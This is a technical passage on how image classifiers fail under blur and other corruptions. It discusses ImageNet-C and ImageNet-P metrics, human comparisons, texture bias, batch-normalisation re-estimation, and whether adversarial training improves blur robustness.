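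Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which makes the score the average error. Any baseline does give a common scale, but the choice still affects close comparisons. Some researchers have moved away from AlexNet as the baseline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average beside mCE. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) drops the division by the baseline's error but keeps the name mCE, so the abbreviation now refers to two quantities. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, keeps the formula but replaces AlexNet with a version of VGG-16. Reporting the raw error rates avoids the problem because readers can then calculate whichever score they prefer.

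### Better accuracy or better robustness?

ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate between the two networks but, apart from that gain, hardly more robust. The raw errors support this conclusion, since clean error fell by about 20 percentage points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and average error on corrupted images fell by about 18, from 79% to 61%.

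The conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead divides a model's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy over the 15 corruptions and ResNet-50 kept 51%. Under glass blur the improvement was smaller, from 31% to 35%.

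Relative mCE can also make a poor classifier look robust, because such a classifier has little accuracy to lose. One that guesses at random does equally badly on sharp and blurred images, so its relative mCE is close to zero, a seemingly perfect score. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes an alternative called effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on altered or unfamiliar images with the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy, based on the results of other models.

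Some newer designs improved in robustness by more than their clean accuracy explains. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested multiscale networks (MSDNet and Multigrid), which process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side. They also tested DenseNets, which pass each layer's output to many later layers, and ResNeXts, which split layers into parallel branches.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
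|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| MSDNet | 24.6% | 73.6 | – |
| Multigrid | 24.6% | 73.3 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. Larger networks also did better, with the larger DenseNet and ResNeXt each scoring 6 or 7 points lower in mCE than its smaller version. Shrinking a network raised the mCE, which was 80.8 for a compact CondenseNet and 84.6 for an even smaller one.

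The gains of about 3 points from multiscale designs deserve more caution. Another team's ordinary ResNet-50, cited in the benchmark's instructions, has an mCE of 80.6, almost 4 points worse than the official baseline. Two versions of the same network can therefore differ by more than the multiscale networks differ from ResNet-50. The multiscale gains also came largely from the noise corruptions, at least for Multigrid, so they are weak evidence about blur.

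These results are from 2019. Training augmentation has since brought ResNet-50 down to 53.6, and the leaderboard *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C* lists 28.2 for DINOv2, which was trained on far more images.

### Unstable answers between nearly identical frames

A classifier can also be unreliable because its answer changes when the image barely does. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of gradual change. Two of these are motion blur and zoom blur, where each frame slightly alters the one before.

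The flip probability is the chance that the classifier's top answer changes from one frame to the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$,

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise. Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, which is again 100 for AlexNet. A similar score, the top-5 distance, measures how much the five most probable answers change order or drop out.

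| Sequence | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-50 flip probability | ResNet-50 flip rate | ResNet-50 top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 9.30% | about 6.0% | 64 | 84 |
| Zoom blur | 5.94% | about 4.3% | 72 | 89 |

Over 30 steps, ResNet-50 would change its answer almost twice on average in a motion blur sequence and a little over once in a zoom blur sequence. Its flip rate averaged 58 over all ten kinds of change and was highest for these two blurs. Better clean accuracy did little to lower the flip rate for zoom blur, which was between 84 and 86 for four networks with clean errors from 25.8% to 31.0%.

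Stability and accuracy under corruption are separate properties. The multiscale networks lowered mCE, but their predictions were not noticeably more stable. A low flip probability isn't enough either, because it is calculated without the correct labels. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score zero, the best possible score. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) avoids this problem by looking for wrong predictions in the frames around a chosen frame of a real video.

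### Should every corruption count equally?

Equal weighting makes glass blur count as much as motion blur, even if photos are rarely taken through frosted glass. The four blurs make up 27% of the score. If they all test much the same ability, a method that improves that ability is credited for it four times.

Laugros and colleagues measured how much the corruptions overlap by training one network on each corruption and testing it on the others. If training on glass blur improves a network's result on defocus blur half as much as training on defocus blur itself would, the transfer in that direction is 0.5. The overlap score averages the transfer in both directions and sets negative results to zero. Using two network designs and 100 ImageNet categories, they found substantial overlap among the corruptions that damage texture: the blurs, the noises, pixelation and JPEG compression.

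They then split the benchmark into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (all four blurs, all three noises and pixelation) and the remaining seven. Four training methods known to lower mCE cut the average corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the first group, but by only 5 to 10 on the second. The first group's higher starting error (81 against 73 for an ordinary ResNet-50) doesn't explain the difference, because the proportional gains were larger there too.

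Laugros and colleagues also devised two corruptions that overlap with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One paints over the image's borders and the other hides a square patch. Three of the four methods made ResNet-50 worse on both. This is direct evidence against the claim that progress on ImageNet-C should indicate general robustness, although two artificial examples can't show how common such failures are.

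A balanced mix of corruption categories also seems to matter when a benchmark is used to estimate robustness on images without synthetic corruptions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) compared thousands of alternative benchmarks and found that those with a more even mix better tracked robustness on five sets of such images.

Similarity between training and test blurs also makes testing less independent of tuning. Gaussian and defocus blur are both smooth local averages, so tuning a model on Gaussian blur partly prepares it for defocus blur. Glass, motion and zoom blur are probably more independent tests, since they displace pixels or smear them in particular directions.

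### Do the labels survive severe blur?

ImageNet-C keeps each photograph's original label at every severity. If a blur has removed the detail needed to identify the object, a wrong answer doesn't reflect a flaw in the classifier. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes severity 5 on the grounds that it often obscures the object, though its experiments used noise, not blur.

The best evidence comes from comparing classifiers with people. For *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 participants online and showed each image for a fifth of a second. They varied the corruption strength from no visible change to the loss of all visual information, rather than using five fixed settings. Their published scores imply that people averaged about 82% accuracy over the whole range of glass blur, against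 47% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so most of ResNet-50's mistakes in that test were avoidable.

But the participants chose from 16 broad categories, and ImageNet has 1,000. A person may recognise a dog through heavy blur but be unable to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. When Dodge and Karam asked people to name dog breeds, accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. Blur seems to make the original label unfair first when the label depends on a fine distinction.

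By a rough calculation, if a fifth of the glass-blurred images at severity 5 were impossible to label, and none at the lower levels, they would raise a model's average error by at most 4 points and its corruption error by about 5. That wouldn't overturn the finding that ResNet-50 was bad at glass blur. In a study that tests only at severity 5, the same images could raise the error by as much as 20 points.

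The five severity settings also leave gaps. Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's glass and motion blur each cover only a third of the range of visual change, compared with 54% for defocus blur. Such gaps can change rankings. Under Gaussian noise, one network beat another on the ImageNet-C files but lost to it over the full range. Reporting the error at each severity as well as the sum would at least show readers whether a model fails on blurred images that people recognize easily or only on images so blurred that their labels may no longer apply.

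## Why classifiers fail on blurred images

People recognise many blurred photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, so missing information can't explain all of its errors. The network may depend on fine detail and texture, which blur removes and people can do without. Or blur may change the typical strength of the signals inside the network, so later layers respond incorrectly to features that are still in the picture.

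Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If blur has removed the information, people should fail on the same images, and no adjustment to the network should help. If the network depends too much on fine detail, a network that relies more on broad shapes should do better. If the signals have only changed strength, rescaling them should restore accuracy without retraining. All three causes can operate at once, and their relative importance can differ between types of blur.

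### People and networks on the same images

In the dog-breed experiment by Dodge and Karam, the Gaussian blur ranged from σ = 2 to σ = 10 pixels. Participants could look at each picture for as long as they liked, with labelled examples of every breed available. Under strong blur, networks trained on sharp photographs assigned almost every dog to one or two breeds, and their errors correlated little with the participants' errors.

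Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a follow-up experiment that removed the advantage of long viewing. They tested eight people in a laboratory on easy categories such as butterfly, crocodile and flamingo. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, too briefly for an eye movement. People scored 99.3% on sharp pictures, and the networks did about as well. Under blur of up to σ = 10, people did far better than networks trained on sharp pictures. Networks further trained on blurred pictures came close to people at most blur strengths, but not at the strongest.

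The trained networks' scores show that much of the information was still in the blurred pictures. People still did better at the strongest blur, which suggests that even these networks did not use all of it. Dodge and Karam caution that colour alone may be enough to recognise such simple categories, so networks might not come as close to human performance on harder ones.

Both experiments used a scoring rule that probably inflates people's results at mild blur. Each picture first appeared at its strongest blur. A correct answer also counted for all the milder levels, while a wrong one brought the picture back later with less blur. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds each time would get credit for about 41% of the pictures by the fifth and mildest level ($1 - 0.9^5$). A network that keeps giving the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts. The comparison at the strongest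 blur avoids this problem because everyone had only one attempt.

Shen and colleagues compared both types and strengths of blur but did not test zoom blur. They matched images by visible damage, using a formula that estimates how much of the original picture's information a viewer can still extract. As damage increased, people's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. The curves for glass, Gaussian and defocus blur were statistically indistinguishable, but the curve for motion blur differed. None of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the full range of any blur, and the gap was larger for blur than for other corruptions.

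People can also cope with stronger Gaussian blur than ImageNet-C's maximum of σ = 6. Jang and Tong estimate that a blur of σ = 8 on a 224-pixel image would make recognition harder for people but not impossible. Lost information is therefore a poor explanation for most errors on broad categories, but a better one for confusion between similar dog breeds.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues devised a test in 2019 that puts texture and shape in conflict. A program fills the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a bottle with the texture of a clock. The label "bottle" then counts as a shape label and "clock" as a texture label. A classifier's shape bias is the number of shape labels divided by the total number of shape and texture labels. For example, a classifier that produces 30 shape labels, 50 texture labels and 20 unrelated ones has a shape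 bias of 30/80, or 37.5%.

Jang and Tong tested eight network designs on images in which shape and texture indicated different objects. Networks trained on sharp photographs mostly classified these images by texture, whereas people favour shape. Versions trained partly on strongly blurred photographs classified them by shape more than 60% of the time, which was still less often than people did.

Some textures, such as a giraffe's patches, are coarse enough to survive a moderate blur. Jang and Tong therefore also tested the networks' sensitivity to fine detail, by showing them striped patterns and recording which stripe width made each unit respond most strongly. Units in the ordinary networks responded most strongly to much finer stripes than units in the blur-trained ones did.

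A network can become tolerant of blur without losing much of its preference for texture. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, networks trained on both sharp and blurred pictures tolerated blur almost as well as humans, but their recognition of overall shape improved only slightly or not at all. They may have learned to use coarse patches of colour and texture instead of outlines. This weakens the texture test as evidence about blur, and experiments that separate coarse from fine detail provide more direct evidence.

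Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on filtered ImageNet photographs. A network given only coarse blobs of colour classified over 30% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 categories. A network given only fine detail, which is almost invisible to people, classified over 50% correctly. Networks can therefore identify objects from either coarse or fine detail, and training only on sharp photographs does nothing to stop them from depending on the fine detail.

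Training can erase a network's ability to use coarse detail. Jang and Tong describe earlier work in which networks were trained on blurry photographs, then on sharper ones. They could recognise blurred objects at first, but soon lost that ability as they learned to use fine detail. The order of training may matter differently for faces. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that training on blurry images before sharp ones gave the best face recognition results across levels of blur.

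### How a Fourier sensitivity map is made

Any image can be broken down into waves, which are regular light and dark stripes of different widths and directions. Yin and colleagues used such waves to find out which level of detail affects a network most. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one wave, $U_{i,j}$, where the position $(i,j)$ stands for its stripe width and direction, and scale it to a standard size.
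2. Add the wave to each test image $X$ with a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $r$, which is either 1 or −1: $$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$
3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images and plot it as a colour at position $(i,j)$.
4. Repeat for the other waves, with the widest stripes at the centre of the map and finer ones farther out.

The ImageNet tests used $v = 15.7$, which by a rough calculation typically changes each pixel value by about 18 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A normally trained ResNet-50 made many errors with all but the widest stripes. Training with added noise made it less sensitive to fine stripes but more sensitive to wide ones.

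To predict the effect of a blur, Yin and colleagues subtract the original image from the blurred one and examine the difference. In the eight-pixel example used earlier to explain averaging, the differences are 0, 0, 0, +30, −30, 0, 0 and 0. The change switches sign from one pixel to the next, so it consists largely of fine detail. They measure this as the share of the total change that remains after a filter $H$ has removed the coarse part, where $C(X)$ is the corrupted image:

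$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Many blurs largely change an image's fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change broad areas of brightness. A network that relies less on fine detail should therefore do better on blur and worse on fog. Yin and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10-C by training a network with a filter in front that removed fine detail from every image. Its accuracy improved on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast.

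Lost information doesn't easily explain this result, because the filter only removes information, yet accuracy on blurred images rose. The result doesn't show whether the failures come from reliance on fine detail or from shifted signals, because the filter also makes sharp and blurred images more alike for the network, which would reduce any shift.

The map is also limited as evidence about blur because it shows the effect of adding fine patterns, whereas blur mostly removes them. False detail could cause errors even in a network that doesn't need the real detail. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes a closer test by Abello and colleagues, who removed individual waves from images and measured the effect on accuracy.

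Findings about sensitivity also depend on how researchers measure it. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes that classifiers are more sensitive to small changes in coarse detail than in fine detail, apparently the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. Both claims may be true, because Modas measured the smallest change that flips an answer, while Yin and colleagues counted the errors caused by a wave of fixed strength.

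Two corruptions with the same mix of coarse and fine detail can also affect a network differently. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The arrangement of the changes in the image evidently matters too, and glass, motion and zoom blur each arrange them differently.

### Correcting the network's internal statistics

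ResNet-50 and many similar networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a common scale. For each feature the network computes, such a layer subtracts the average signal $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After training, the network normally keeps the averages and standard deviations from its training images. These can be wrong for blurred images. Suppose an edge feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp photographs, but 4 and 1.6 on blurred ones. A signal of 6 is strong for a blurred photograph, and the statistics for blurred photographs would convert it to +1.25. The stored statistics convert it to −1, so a clear edge reaches the next layer as a weak signal.

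Re-estimating the statistics fixes this mismatch. The tester runs a batch of blurred images through the network, computes new averages and standard deviations, and uses them in place of the stored ones. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the network's learned weights. If accuracy rises, the blurred images must still have contained the useful features.

Small batches give unreliable averages. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the stored average $\mu_s$ with the new average $\mu_t$ from $n$ test images:

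$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

They combine the variances in the same way. The stored values count as much as $N$ extra images would. With one test image and $N$ = 16, the mCE of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 71.4. It reached 65.0 with eight images and 62.2 with all 50,000. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently found a similar benefit. With 32 images per corruption and severity level, they raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

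Schneider and colleagues report that re-estimation lowered error on every ImageNet-C corruption, but the blur corruptions improved least as a group. The table shows ResNet-50's average error before and after re-estimation. The last column gives the fraction of the added error that re-estimation removed, where added error is the error above the network's 23.9% on clean images.

| Corruptions | Error before | Error after | Added error removed |
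|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 42% |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 33% |
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 30% |
| Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 22% |
| Gaussian blur | 58.1% | 57.4% | 2% |

The most informative result is that correcting the statistics barely helped with Gaussian blur, even though people cope well with it. This is probably because ResNet-50 depends on fine detail that the blur almost removes, and rescaling cannot restore it. However, the correction adjusts only the average and spread of each feature, so a more complicated shift could also remain.

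The size of the shift doesn't fully predict the errors either. Schneider and colleagues measured how far the statistics shifted at each severity of Gaussian blur, and fitted a line relating that distance to the error rate. For the other four blurs, the line predicted an average error of 54.5%, but the actual average was 64.9%. At least some of those blurs must therefore cause more errors than Gaussian blur does for the same shift.

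Re-estimation works only when the images in a batch share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, it reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The benefit also disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The mCE barely changed for a smaller network (from 51.7 to 51.6) and rose from 45.7 to 47.3 for a larger one. A simple shift in the statistics is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining errors of those networks.

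Other test-time methods also change the network's weights, for example by training the network on its own predictions. They may recover more accuracy, but their gains are weaker evidence of why the classifier fails on blurred images, because the network is learning new features as well as rescaling old ones.

### Glass blur and false detail

ResNet-50 makes more errors on glass-blurred images than their loss of fine detail would suggest. Glass blur combines smoothing with random displacement, which together give an overall width of roughly 1.2 pixels at severity 1 and 3.8 pixels at severity 5. The widths for Gaussian blur are 1 and 6 pixels, and by this measure glass blur is milder from severity 2 upward. Yet ResNet-50 misclassifies about 73% of glass-blurred images, compared with 58% of Gaussian-blurred ones.

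The displacement probably explains the difference, because it creates small patterns that were not in the photograph, and the final smoothing doesn't remove them all. A network sensitive to fine patterns can therefore respond to false detail as well as miss the real detail. People seem much less affected, since Shen and colleagues found no significant difference in human accuracy between glass and Gaussian blur at equal visible damage.

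Shen and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs, which a program had repainted so that texture no longer identified the object. This training encourages a network to use shape. The table compares this network with an ordinary ResNet-50 on glass blur and median blur. Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. "Answers kept" is the share of blurred images that received the same label as their sharp originals. All figures are averages over the full range of visible damage, and the human accuracies are calculated from the published scores.

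| Measure | Median blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, people | about 84% | about 82% |
| Accuracy, ordinary ResNet-50 | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy, stylised ResNet-50 | 52.2% | 33.4% |
| Answers kept, ordinary ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 50.2% |
| Answers kept, stylised ResNet-50 | 60.5% | 39.7% |

The stylised network's predictions stayed the same slightly more often than the ordinary network's under median blur, but much less often under glass blur. A difference in accuracy on sharp photographs can't easily explain this, because the measure compares each network's predictions with its own earlier ones. Learning to use shape may not help when the corruption makes outlines ragged. However, this result comes from one network and one training method, and the formula used to match visible damage may not fully capture displaced pixels.

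The evidence suggests that classifiers fail on glass blur more because they are sensitive to missing and false fine patterns than because information is lost. Jang and Tong found that training on Gaussian blur also improves accuracy on glass blur, which suggests that missing detail is part of the problem. It is less clear how much shifted statistics contribute.

### Motion and zoom blur

Motion blur smears an image in one direction, so some fine detail remains even at high severity, but the network may have to recognise an object from edges that run only one way.

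Reliance on fine detail is also the best-supported explanation for why classifiers fail on motion blur, but there is less evidence for it than with Gaussian blur. Shen and colleagues found that people outperform networks on motion-blurred images, so lost information isn't the whole cause. People respond to motion blur differently from other blurs, so results from Gaussian blur are a poor guide to how much recognisable information motion blur leaves.

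Shifted statistics may matter more for motion and zoom blur than for Gaussian blur. If defocus blur, which is also a smooth local average, improved by only about one percentage point after re-estimation, then glass, motion and zoom blur must have improved by an average of about 12 points to produce the overall gain. That would be a little over a quarter of the error these three blurs add. The estimate assumes that defocus blur behaves like Gaussian blur, and it doesn't show how the gain divides among the other three.

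Zoom blur has the least direct evidence, because neither Dodge and Karam nor Shen and colleagues showed people zoom-blurred images. Networks trained on Gaussian blur do better on it, which suggests some reliance on fine detail. The cause of an error may also depend on where the object is. Errors on objects near the edge, where zoom blur does most damage, could be due to lost information. Errors on objects in the middle are more likely to come from the network's sensitivity to the overlapping outlines around them. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing people and networks the same zoom-blurred photographs and comparing their errors by the object's distance from the centre.

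## Whether defences against adversarial examples help with blur

The small false patterns that glass blur creates seem to cause errors in ResNet-50, and adversarial perturbations are also small patterns. If both failures have the same cause, a defence against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues argue this for adversarial examples and errors on noisy images, and the evidence for noise supports them well. The evidence for blur is mixed. Adversarial training helped on 32-pixel images, especially those with glass blur, but mostly made performance worse on full-size ImageNet photographs.

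### From errors in noise to the nearest error

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values, which are scaled here from 0 to 1. A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An image close to a boundary has an adversarial example nearby.

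Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at distance $d$ from a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, because the rest moves it parallel to the boundary. That part is a single Gaussian random number with standard deviation $s$, however many dimensions the space has. The classifier errs when this number exceeds $d$, so its error rate $m$ on noisy copies of the image is

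$$m = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the boundary is at a distance of about 0.23.

The noise is typically far longer, at $s$ times the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 39 for the 224-pixel photograph. A classifier that gets 99% of the noisy copies right therefore still misclassifies some image about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.23 changes each pixel value by less than a fifth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, while the noise changes it by about 25 steps. On this account, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because in a space with very many dimensions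 even a small error rate in noise implies errors this close to the original.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line, but the formula is less accurate for individual images. Noise with $s = 0.08$ turned a photograph of a panda into a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

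A second result, from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ causes errors at a rate $m$ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy images, but adversarial examples usually start from clean ones.

Adversarial training can make a network less robust even to noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which protects against small changes and violates the assumption that the decision boundary is flat.

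### Why the argument does not carry over to blur

The derivation relies on noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. Defocus blur moves a given photograph to one particular point, so the classifier is either right or wrong about it and there is no error rate to put into the formula. Let $Bx$ be the blurred version of image $x$, and let $w$ be the direction, of length 1, that leads straight to a flat boundary at distance $d$. The classifier fails when

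$$w\cdot(Bx - x) > d$$

Whether a blur changes the classifier's output depends on how far it moves the image towards the decision boundary. An image 0.23 from the boundary keeps its label if the blur moves it parallel to the boundary, but an image ten times as far away can still be misclassified if the blur moves it directly towards the boundary. The random angle in motion blur adds only a narrow range of possible directions. Glass blur is the most similar to noise because it displaces pixels at random, but it leaves an evenly coloured patch of sky unchanged.

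Blurred images are also far from their sharp originals. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured the average distance between sharp and blurred images in CIFAR-10-C.

| Corruption | Distance at severity 1 | Distance at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Zoom blur | 3.04 | 5.40 |
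| Glass blur | 4.70 | 6.28 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |

Their training worked best with perturbations of length at most 0.1. Even the mildest defocus blur moves an image more than four times that far, well outside the region that the training covers. If such training helps with blur, it must be because the network has learned different features.

The distance a corruption moves an image is a poor predictor of how hard the image is to classify. The strongest brightness change moves an image by 12.95, twice as far as the strongest glass blur, yet an ordinary network classified 93.3% of brightened images correctly and only 56.6% of glass-blurred ones.

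### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled training images.
2. For each image it searches for the change, within a size limit, that most increases the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
3. It keeps the original label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.
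4. It moves to the next batch and searches again, because the new weights have different weak points.

In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the change to image $x$ with label $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size limit. Researchers measure size in two ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value, and papers usually give it in steps on the 0 to 255 scale. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the total distance. The search in step 2 is only approximate, so the trained network comes with no guarantee, even inside the limit.

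A larger limit protects against larger perturbations but, past a certain point, reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers who want security against attacks often choose a limit of 8 steps. The choice of limit greatly affects how well a classifier handles blur.

### Gains on 32-pixel images

Ford and colleagues compared three WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C. One was trained normally, one on images with added Gaussian noise ($s$ up to 0.1), and one adversarially. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

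| Blur | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 85.5% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Glass | 51.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Motion | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Zoom | 79.9% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian | 75.3% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

Adversarial training did better than noise training on every type of blur. Compared with ordinary training, it produced a very large gain on glass blur, moderate gains on Gaussian and zoom blur, and small losses on defocus and motion blur. It also reduced accuracy on fog from 90.4% to 72.7% and on reduced contrast from 92.2% to 77.0%.

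Adversarial training's lead over noise training is probably partly due to how the noise was added. Ford and colleagues added noise to every training image. When Kireev and colleagues did the same with a smaller network, ResNet-18, its accuracy on motion blur was 72.0%. Adding noise to only half of the images raised accuracy to 82.2%, compared with 82.3% for adversarial training. Training with noise on half of the images also came within one percentage point of adversarial training on defocus and zoom blur, and was two points more accurate on glass blur.

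Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks at a range of $\ell_\infty$ limits. These are their results for WideResNet-28-10, with the limit in units of 1/255.

| Limit | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 67.3% | 34.1% | 59.1% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
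| 2 | 86.7% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 85.6% | 74.4% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 85.1% | 81.6% | 80.8% | 83.7% | 68.0% | 50.4% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 42.0% |
| 12 | 71.5% | 69.8% | 68.4% | 70.6% | 52.5% | 38.2% |

The rise from 34% to 82% on glass blur is measured against a weak ordinary network, which classified only 85.5% of unaltered images correctly and had trained for 50 passes through the data while the others had 200. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Ford and colleagues tested is a fairer baseline. Against it, the gain on glass blur at a limit of 4 shrinks from 48 points to about 31, and the gains on defocus and motion blur disappear. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two papers, but the pattern matches what Ford and colleagues found in their own experiments.

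The decline at larger limits does not depend on the baseline. Networks do worse on all four blurs at a limit of 8 than at 4, and worse again at 12. Sridhar and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the network's last internal signals, which a unit passes on if they are positive and sets to zero if they are negative. In networks trained with small limits, these signals are farther from zero on average, so a large change such as blur may be less likely to change their sign. Their evidence is a correlation across networks, and they did not test the explanation by changing the signals directly.

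### The case for small perturbations

Kireev and colleagues argue that adversarial training got a poor reputation for handling corruptions because other researchers tested published networks whose perturbation limits were suited to defending against attacks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of about 74.6% over all 15 corruptions. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual limit of 8 steps and 82.7% with a limit of 1 step.

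They then trained the same network with eight different $\ell_2$ limits. The table shows five of them beside ordinary training.

| $\ell_2$ limit | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 83.8% | 56.6% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| 0.05 | 86.2% | 72.9% | 81.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 86.5% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
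| 0.5 | 83.7% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 77.8% | 73.7% |

At a limit of 0.1, accuracy improves on every blur, including defocus and motion, where Ford and colleagues had seen small losses. Accuracy on unaltered images falls modestly, from 95.1% to 93.6%. Accuracy on fog and contrast still drops, even at the smallest limit in the study. Glass blur again differs from the other blurs, gaining by far the most and doing best at a larger limit.

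One objection to choosing the limit by its score on the test corruptions is that this tunes the network to the test. Kireev and colleagues chose again using only the four spare corruptions and got the same limits on CIFAR-10. This only partly answers the objection, because one of the four is Gaussian blur, which is closely related to defocus blur, one of the test corruptions.

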